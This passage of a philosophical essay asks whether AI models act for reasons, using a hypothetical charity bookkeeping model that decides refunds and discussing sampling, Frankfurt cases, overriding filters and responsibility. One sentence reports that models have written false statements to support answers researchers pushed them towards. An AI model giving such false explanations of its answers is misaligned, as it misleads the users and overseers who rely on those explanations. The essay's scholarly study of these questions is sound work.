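Suppose the model changes its decision in 90 of 100 cases where it should and in 5 of 100 where it shouldn't. Its score is the difference between the two rates, 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. A model that never changes its decision scores 0, and so does one that always changes it, although Porter's criterion would count the model that always changes its decision as responsive.

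Sampling makes some effects easier to see. Suppose a weak reason to keep the money lowers the chance of a refund from 0.98 to 0.60. The greedy version gives the refund in both cases, so the effect doesn't show in its decisions. In 50 sampled runs of each case, we would expect about 49 refunds without the reason and 30 with it. Sampled replies can also differ when the reasons are the same, so a single pair of replies is weak evidence of an effect. In both versions, though, the sensitivity to reasons comes from how the weights turn the prompt into scores.

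Some critics think a system could pass such tests without responding to reasons. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes the sceptical view that current systems act in accordance with reasons but not *for* them. The bookkeeping model might refund the money because the word "duplicate" appears in the ledger, whether or not the donor is owed it. Researchers can test this by changing the ledger's wording and the facts one at a time. The model's own explanation is unreliable evidence, since models have written false statements to support answers that researchers had pushed them towards.

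*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises an objection that no such experiment could answer. It accepts guidance control as the right standard and says that a system's organisation matters, not whether it has experiences. But it holds that a system whose responsiveness is *entirely* a matter of optimisation against a fixed reward lacks the process that constitutes responsiveness to reasons. Two models with identical weights, one trained on a fixed reward and the other through years of argument with people, would respond identically to every change of reasons, so the objection must concern their histories. Fischer and Ravizza's account allows for such an objection because it requires that the mechanism be the agent's own, but the objection still needs an explanation of why this difference in training would matter.

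*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that optimisation-based systems cannot be norm-responsive. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026), by contrast, would credit an AI system with an ethics of its own if moral reasoning, intention and reflection explained the system's conduct better than imposed rules or training alone. It grants that a perfect mimic is possible in principle, and that opponents may say moral responsibility depends on subjective experience. That objection is stronger against attributing moral responsibility than against attributing agency, in the sense of acting on goals and representations.

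### What carries over from Frankfurt cases

Suppose the charity installs a filter that would turn any decision to keep a duplicate payment into a refund. The model decides on its own to refund a duplicate payment, so the filter does nothing. No other outcome was possible, but the model reached its decision as it would have without the filter. If it was acting on its goals before the charity installed the filter, it still is. So Frankfurt's observation that a controller that never intervenes doesn't affect how an act comes about applies to agency too.

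An active controller is different because, if the filter overrides the model, the refund comes from the filter. The title of *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* states a similar thesis about manipulation in general. If that thesis is right, when researchers reverse a model's decision by altering its internal activity, the new output may not be the model's action. Such experiments can still show which internal states control the model's behaviour.

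Widerker's distinction between a sign that guarantees a decision and one that only makes it likely applies to any process, so it also applies to learned systems. A probe may predict the refund reliably, while the weights, prompt and seed together guarantee it. But the distinction troubled Fischer only because libertarians deny that people are responsible for determined choices. Someone who asks only whether the model acts on goals can accept that its decision was determined. The W-defence and the drowning-baby argument don't apply here, since they concern blame and credit.

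Philosophers who think that nothing acts in a determined world would disagree. One of them is Helen Steward, whose idea that things can be up to an agent influenced van Lier and Muñoz-Gil. The greedy version would not meet her requirement of an open alternative, and neither would the sampled version, because its seed settles every draw. A radioactive source of random numbers would leave the outcome open, but the outcome would then depend on the source and still not be up to the model.

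List distinguishes free will from moral responsibility. He thinks great apes plausibly have free will in his sense, but that moral responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought. Martela suggests that responsibility may move from developers to AI agents as the agents become more autonomous, while Keshet says it remains with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them. If the bookkeeping model wrongly kept a donor's money, the charity could agree that the model had acted on its own goals and still owe the donor an apology.
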